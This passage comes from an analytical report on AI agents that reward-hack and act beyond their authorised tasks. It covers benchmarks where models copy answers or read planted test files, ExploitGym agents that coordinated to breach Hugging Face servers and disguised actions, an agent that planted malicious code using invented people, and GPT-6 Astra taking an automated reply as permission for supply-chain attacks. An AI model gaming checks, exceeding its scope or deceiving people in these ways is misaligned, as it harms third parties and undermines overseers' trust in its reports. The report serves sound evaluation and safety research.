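These comparisons all strengthened the search by adding steps. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, instead made the search more efficient at a fixed budget. They started with a simplified version of AIDE and had another agent propose 99 rewrites of its code over eight days. While working on a task, each version of AIDE could see only a public score. The researchers' system accepted a rewrite only if it improved the average score on hidden data, which happened seven times.

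They then tested three of the versions on kernel tasks that had not been used in the selection. The original reward-hacked in 55 per cent of the 38 cases, an intermediate version in 39 per cent and the final version in 32 per cent. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, did so in 39 per cent. The final version also did better than the original on four other benchmarks, so here a stronger search came with less reward hacking.

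This is useful counter-evidence, but it comes from one lineage of agents. The fall from 55 to 32 per cent is nine cases out of 38, and Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which rewrites caused it. One rewrite added to the prompt a reminder that hidden data would determine the final score, which could reduce hacking without any change to the search. Weco also has a commercial interest in the result.

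### Larger programs, stronger models and richer tests

Gaps tended to be wider on tasks that needed more code. For each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, the 90th-percentile gap grew by 27 or 28 percentage points (SpecBench gives both figures). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But the fitted trend has an R² of 0.21, so length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

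The short and long tasks also differ in programming language and in the number of tests per line of code. Most of the short tasks are in Python, and nearly all of the long ones are in C. Short tasks average 53 visible tests for about 5,100 lines of code, or roughly ten per thousand lines. Long tasks average 54 for about 45,600 lines, or roughly one per thousand. Part of the trend may therefore reflect weaker evaluators rather than longer work.

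Zhao and colleagues ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and found that stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out test results. Nearly all the models passed almost every visible test, but the weaker ones passed far fewer held-out tests.

The researchers also added tests of combined features to the visible set. On one database task, this reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points. That task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about nine points, so the improvement is equivalent to passing about three more of them. On the compiler task, the added tests increased the gap by 25 points. On several other tasks, the gap hardly changed.

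If agents had mostly been exploiting the absence of these tests, adding them should have helped more often. Zhao and colleagues suggest that richer tests help when an agent can build the combined features but has had no reason to. If the agent can't build them, more tests may only give it more individual cases to patch.

### How much of the gap is hacking

Zhao and colleagues also inspected some of the programs by hand and found that deliberate exploits such as the lookup table were rare. Far more often, the features worked separately but failed together, or the program mishandled unusual cases. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones. Its code for grouping rows could not find columns that its code for joining tables had produced.

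This is reward hacking by the broad definition. However, the program is the kind of database the specification described, with serious bugs, rather than an out-of-scope solution. A human programmer who relied on the same tests could make the same mistakes.

Claude's C Compiler, which nobody had optimised for SpecBench, shows how much the gap can include. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, and the compiler's developers tested it on a separate set of more than 900 C programs.

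| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early compiler from the AIDE run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Lookup table from the same run | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

Nearly all of the last gap came from tests that contained invalid programs. For example, a compiler should reject a program that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters, but Claude's C Compiler accepted it. Its developers had tested it only on valid programs. Zhao and colleagues regard this as reward hacking of the developers' test set, but it could equally be an ordinary oversight in testing.

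A small gap is not a sign of quality, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. In the table, Claude's C Compiler has a larger gap than the early AIDE compiler, although it is much better.

Held-out tests can show that a program fails, but not why. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark of reward hacking in programming, compared held-out tests with a language model that judged the agent's work. The judge was very good at recognising clear cases of hacking, and adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly. To learn how search affects deliberate exploits, researchers would need to repeat SpecBench's step-by-step measurement and count exploits separately from bugs.

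### Recording what agents do

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) counts exploits by logging an agent's actions. In one task, the agent has to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 instead found a list of the correct answers in a folder of grading data and copied them in two calls. Its answer was correct, so comparing visible and held-out scores would have shown no gap, but Thaman's record of the agent's actions shows the exploit.

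The benchmark's tasks include data processing, log analysis, program optimisation and file reconstruction. Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data or tighter limits, but left the available exploits unchanged. The table shows six of the 13 models.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate | Exploit rate on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
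| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and the initial training on text. R1-Zero was then trained with reinforcement learning alone, while V3's later training relied mainly on examples of good answers. Thaman regards the increase from 0.6 per cent for V3 to 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero as strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with more exploits, but he calls the comparison observational because all of the later training differed. R1-Zero may also search for longer, as reasoning models generally do.

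Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but one had no recorded exploits on the standard versions and the other used exploits in 11.8 per cent of cases. Capability alone therefore does not determine the exploit rate. Training that discourages exploits could explain the difference, as could different amounts of reinforcement learning.

All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the harder versions. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder versions and 12 on the standard ones. These results fit the earlier stop-at-first-success calculation, in which exploits make up more of the successes as honest solutions become rarer. Agents may also explore more when a task is hard, which gives them more chances to notice an exploit.

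Thaman also tested chains of up to seven tasks, where each task needs the results of the one before. Exploit rates rose sharply when chains reached five tasks, then levelled off. In every family of tasks, the fifth is the first that the agent cannot check for itself. If longer chains just gave the agent more opportunities to exploit, the rate should have risen more steadily. But each model attempted only five chains of each length.

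### Exploits planted by the researchers

Another way to count exploits is to plant opportunities for them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) put a folder called "admin" into 89 command-line tasks. The folder contained the reference solution and the tests, with a note explaining what they were for. Software logged every time an agent opened one of these files. The agents ran with either no warning or one of four increasingly specific warnings.

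| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using leaked information | Do not open solutions or tests | Do not read "admin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

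The general warning roughly halved the hacking rate for four models, but Gemini hacked more after it. In one run, GLM-5.2 executed the files in the forbidden folder on the grounds that the instruction had banned only reading them.

The figures for runs without a warning are harder to interpret because the note in the folder did not forbid using the files. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read them and offered to start again without them. The other columns are better evidence of out-of-scope behaviour because the instructions set a limit. All the rates are lower bounds on reward hacking, since the software recorded only the planted exploits.

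Under the general warning, half of the first hacks occurred in the first quarter of the run. The folder was easy to find, so a longer search would probably have added few discoveries. The experiment mostly measures whether agents choose an exploit rather than how well they search for one.

Discovery took longer in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), an earlier study that used games and puzzles. In one experiment, three models each played 20 series of ten Wordle games and could remember the earlier games in a series. They often found the file with the hidden answer only after several games, and then almost always cheated again. More search raised the chance of finding the file, and memory let the models use what they had found in every later game. When the study made three puzzles harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, most models hacked more often.

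The ranking of models differs between these tests. Of the four models that Roth, Bercovich and Efroni compared across several benchmarks, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on their own benchmark and least often on *ImpossibleBench*. All four models cheated on between 78 and 100 per cent of the tasks on *ImpossibleBench*, but none exceeded 2 per cent on *EvilGenie*.

### Why capability lowers one measure and raises another

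A stronger model can have a smaller gap on SpecBench and still use more exploits. Suppose two models pass every visible test. In most runs, each model makes a real attempt at the program, and in the rest it writes a lookup table that fails every held-out test.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a lookup table | 2% | 10% |
| Held-out tests that its honest programs pass | 50% | 90% |
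| Average gap | 51 points | 19 points |

The stronger model cheats five times as often, but its average gap falls by 32 points because its honest programs are much better. Lookup tables account for 2 of the weaker model's 51 points and 10 of the stronger model's 19. These invented figures show how SpecBench's result can hold even as the exploit rate rises.

The difference is even greater when the exploit is to copy a correct answer, because the copy passes the held-out tests too. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured this kind of exploit for Cursor, which sells a coding tool. Like Sun and colleagues, Jain ran agents on SWE-bench tasks with and without the web access and repository history that could reveal the official fix. The table gives the results on SWE-bench Multilingual for three successive Claude models at maximum effort.

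| Model | Open access | Restricted access | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |

The models' restricted scores improved by about six points, so they became better at solving the tasks, but their scores with open access improved by about 15. OpenAI's models did not show the same trend. GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points and GPT-5.5 lost 3.4 at the same effort setting. Restricting the web also removes legitimate sources of help, so copied fixes may not account for all of the difference.

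The later Claude model also copied fixes it could probably have worked out itself. On SWE-bench Pro, an automated auditor judged that 63 per cent of Opus 4.8's successful solutions used a fix the model had looked up. Those solutions covered about 55 per cent of all tasks. Restricting access lowered the model's score by 14 points, from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. If the restriction affected nothing else, the model could solve about three-quarters of those tasks without the published fix.

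Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, had already tested the effect of capability under more controlled conditions. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic and diabetes treatment, and in the video game Riverraid. They kept each reward fixed while varying the size of the agent's network, and in some cases the length of training or the precision of the agent's actions and observations.

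The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these the agent's behaviour changed abruptly. In one case, which resembled the blocked on-ramps in *Correlated Proxies*, smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. Testing only small networks would have given little warning of this change.

In another case, the proxy rewarded the agent for flying a plane in Riverraid for as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was its game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and scored more points. Greater capability therefore improved both the proxy and the true reward. The nine cases cannot be used to estimate a general rate of failure, because the researchers designed all of the rewards to be flawed.

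### Making exploits harder to use

Thaman also changed the environment without changing the models. He restricted access to files, protected the grading code, checked each step and enforced a strict output format. Across all models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the share of tasks solved fell only from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. The models had therefore not needed most of the exploits to solve the tasks.

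Finding every weakness is harder. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers asked three leading models to hack 1,860 command-line tasks. The models found exploits in 409 of them, including 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0. These figures don't measure how often an agent would exploit the tasks without being asked.

Blocking one exploit often left others. A single task could accept a fake software package, a fake running process or a fake program file as evidence of success. The researchers therefore treat repairing the tests as a search too, and look for new exploits after every fix. They give the same model more computing time for this work, to see whether a weaker model can make the tests resistant to exploits by a stronger one.

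## Agents that acted beyond their authorised task

A coding agent that submits a lookup table spoils only its own program, but an agent with network access can harm other people, because it often has to try an action to find out whether it works. A delivery planner can compare a thousand routes on a map, and the 999 it rejects affect nobody, whereas a company has to deal with every attempt an agent makes to get into its server, including the ones that fail.

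An agent also has options its designers didn't have in mind. If it can run any command, it can try to reach every machine on its network, and some of those machines may belong to people who know nothing about the task.

Companies often run many copies of an agent at once, which strengthens the search, especially if the copies can share what they find. Suppose an out-of-scope route has three steps, and each agent has a 1 per cent chance of discovering any given step.

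| Search | Chance of finding all three steps |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.0001% |
| 700 agents working separately | 0.07% |
| 700 agents sharing discoveries | 99.7% |

Agents that share their discoveries need only one of them to find each step, whereas without sharing a single agent must find every step. If each of 700 agents has a 1 per cent chance of finding a given step, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99^700, or 99.9 per cent. This assumes that discoveries are independent. Copies of one model tend to try similar things, so a real group would gain less from its size. But sharing also lets agents that would never have looked for the route read about it and use it.

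### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report. Three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

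ExploitGym is a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions allowed only that flaw and warned that other approaches would not count.

To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It also left out the system prompts and the automatic review of risky actions that it uses in its products. The agents ran in separate sandboxes without direct internet access but could install software through a shared internal service. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

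Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw gave an attacker no way to reach the flag. The designers of ExploitGym put the share at 30 to 40 per cent. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed when the agents began to communicate. An unsolved task therefore came up about 47 times as often as a solved one. If a task has no honest solution, every success is an exploit, which is an extreme case of the earlier calculation for searches that stop at the first success.

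| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another in the shared software service |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity brings the service down, and OpenAI replaces it and blocks the known weaknesses |
| 8 July | Agents in new ExploitGym runs find another way to leave messages |
| 10 July | An agent finds exposed Hugging Face credentials and shares them |
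| 11 July | Agents gain control of Hugging Face servers |
| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs stop at once, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates an alert and connects its agents to the attack |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

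One agent found the credentials and, a day later, a weakness that exposed data from a server. Another then found a way to run commands on that server. Both posted their results, and hundreds of other agents built on them, so no agent needed to find the whole route itself.

The board also allowed some experiments whose results a lone agent could not have used. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot learn from how the scorer treats that answer. Some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had stopped. Others risked breaking their own target programs to see what would happen. Agents with little budget left often ran these tests, sometimes under pressure from the agents that coordinated the work.

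### Why the agents kept searching

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already found an exploit that let them work out the flag for any task, including the impossible ones. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject flags obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had not included this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

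The agents spent days looking for ways to make a false solution look legitimate. The possibility of a stricter evaluator led them to search for a more elaborate exploit rather than return to the intended method, which many of them had good reason to think was impossible.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the classifier had to name one main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

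OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions, as Fortune (2026) did in July. The investigators did not check the classifications in detail, and many agents had both motives, so the accounts may differ mostly in emphasis. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a passing score without completing the task.

Many agents wrote in their transcripts that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. These statements are hard to reconcile with *Fortune*'s other suggestion, that the models may not have considered the work cheating. One agent refused to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart any servers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told *Fortune* that the agent had been somewhat cautious and had not been trying to break things.

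More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board soon joined the attack. These agents had already found the board, most had probably been looking for ways to cheat, and all were reading the same messages, so this rate doesn't show how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face on their own. The 700 attackers' decisions were closer to a single group decision than to 700 independent ones.

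Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of why the agents acted as they did.

### Finding, choosing and harm in the incident

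The incident gives some evidence on each factor in the three-way split between finding an exploit, choosing it and the harm it does.

More search made the agents more likely to find the board that other agents had built. OpenAI gave them different reasoning budgets, some far larger than any in its products, and reports that participation could rise with the number of reasoning tokens. This is better evidence about the effect of search than a comparison between models. But agents with larger budgets also ran for longer, so they had more time to come across the board. The effect might have been much smaller if every agent had been properly isolated.

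Training probably affected both the agents' ability to find unauthorised methods and their tendency to choose them. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training runs and found that cheating had increased as they went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent gained control of the underlying system and changed the time there, which also earned a reward.

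These rewards would have favoured similar behaviour later. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common in one of the runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents hardly changed, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. The research model had also trained while the earlier message board existed.

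These trends were observed during training, not in a controlled experiment. The model was also becoming more capable, so it may have both found more exploits and become more willing to use them. To separate these effects, researchers would have to train one copy of the model with the loopholes and one without, then give both the same exploits and search budget.

Instructions can also change the choice without retraining. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product, Codex, could reduce this rate by a factor of more than 100. Because both changed together, it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the instructions. The result does suggest that a model's attack rate in a bare testing environment is a poor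 predictor of its rate in a product.

The harm depended on what the agents could reach. The same attack on a simulated copy of Hugging Face would have revealed the same behaviour without exposing anyone's data. Slow detection increased the harm. A monitoring tool had flagged unusual activity from an ExploitGym run on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop it. OpenAI did not realise that its agents were behind the attack until a week after Hugging Face cut off their access.

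### How cheating distorts a measured ability

If the agents had submitted the flags they worked out, their ExploitGym scores would have greatly overstated their skill. A model that could honestly solve every task that any model had solved would score 78 per cent. With the general exploit, it could have scored 100 per cent without learning to break into any more programs.

Removing the cheating from the results afterwards does not necessarily reveal a model's true ability. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 30. If it could have solved 10 of the 20 honestly without the exploit, its true ability is 60 per cent.

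| How the evaluator treats cheating | Measured ability |
|---|---|
| Counts it as success | 70% |
| Counts it as failure | 50% |
| Leaves those tasks out | 62.5% |

The third rule comes closest here, but only because of the numbers in the example. If the model could not have solved any of the 20 tasks without the exploit, counting them as failures would have been right. The evaluator cannot know which rule to use without rerunning the tasks with the exploit removed.

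Cheating can also make a model look weaker. Some agents on the board gave up their own tasks to run experiments for the others, so an ordinary score would count them as unable to do the work. Evaluators also need reliable records to identify cheating, but in at least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied, or about 7 per cent, an agent had disguised one action as another. All the cases they found were small tests of the method, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

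### An evaluation on the open internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. The agents were free to use the real internet, mainly so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

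| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

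The 19 actions were not independent. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and reused the public messages, accounts and files it left behind. Because this material stayed on the internet, they did not need a message board like the one at OpenAI. A simple comparison of 9 runs in 43 with 1 in 35 therefore makes the figures seem more informative about the two models than they are.

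The task's limits were also not entirely clear. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the simulated networks that the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems that they were not. It did not specify how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules.

This looks much like the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, but that does not fully explain it, because some agents went out of scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that mistakes a real website for part of a simulation calls for a different remedy from one that knows the website is real and attacks it anyway.

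### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI published a test of the same kind of behaviour in a simulated environment, where no real systems were at risk. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the cyber classifiers switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the share of runs in which each model completed a *supply-chain attack*, which means getting malicious code into software that other people use.

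| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

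The figures in the table reflect both willingness to attack and skill at completing an attack, so they do not by themselves show that a stronger search carries a greater risk. If Sol and Astra had been equally willing, each attempting an attack in 40 per cent of runs, and Sol had succeeded in 16 per cent of its attempts and Astra in 73 per cent, the results would be almost exactly those in the table. However, AISI reports that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models, so skill at completing attacks probably does not explain the whole difference.

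Even if Astra had a higher rate of attempts than Sol, that would not show that stronger search was the cause. Astra was trained differently from Sol, and OpenAI describes it as better at finding and exploiting software flaws and able to do so with far fewer tokens. It may therefore search more efficiently, know more about software, judge its options differently, or do all three.

According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, Astra proposed the unauthorised attack after the researchers gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts, so it did not do all of the searching itself. Providing such a summary is an efficient way to study what a model does when it is stuck, but it does not show how often the model would get stuck in ordinary work. The models may also have noticed that the environment was simulated, which AISI considers the main limitation of the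 test. A model might attack more readily if it knows nobody can get hurt, or hold back if it suspects that its behaviour is being tested.

AISI could measure the effect of search by running Astra alone with several token budgets, keeping the instructions and starting point the same, and counting the attacks it considered, attempted and completed. If a larger budget increased only the number of completed attacks, more search would be making the model better at carrying out attacks without making it more likely to attempt them.

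### Why OpenAI reached a different conclusion about Astra

In the document that accompanied Astra's release, however, OpenAI reported that the model was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope in the company's own tests. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its internal use of Codex and counted signs of serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, or about 6 and 13 per 10,000 tasks.

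Both sets of results can be right. Most of the coding tasks probably had an honest solution, so a model seldom had much to gain by going out of scope. AISI's test began after the permitted approaches had failed. A model could behave better than its predecessor on the coding tasks and worse in AISI's test.

Astra had fewer flags overall, but more for searching for credentials. The overall rate of misbehaviour could therefore fall while the kind that led to the Hugging Face attack became more common. Astra's flagged cases included using a service's credentials to read Slack messages and changing a script to get around a safeguard. OpenAI warns that the model's awareness of being tested limits what the results show.

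OpenAI delayed the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, at about the time AISI published its simulation. Punto Informatico attributes the delay to concern that existing safeguards may not be enough for future models, but cites no statement from OpenAI. Even if that was the reason, it does not show whether stronger search had made the model more dangerous.

### Finding routes that nobody planned

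A test that AISI published in December 2026 gives clearer evidence about what newer models can find. Designers plant weaknesses in most simulated networks, so they know at least one route to the goal in advance. Zero Energy, a small simulated company network with strong defences, had no planted route. The agents had to gain administrative control of its research systems without hints.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
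|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and the run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra gained access in about a third of the time and at 40 per cent of the cost, so its search was also more efficient.

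A fault in the network also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. OpenAI had made a similar mistake with its shared software service, which also allowed something the testers had not planned. AISI's test had no internet access, so the fault changed the difficulty of the test but affected nobody outside it. The network also had no human defenders, and some of its usual protections were off.

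Both models were authorised to break in, so they stayed within scope by doing so. The results show that they are much better than Sol at finding routes nobody had prepared for them. The test cannot show whether they would use such a route against a system they had been told to leave alone, because the whole network was a permitted target.
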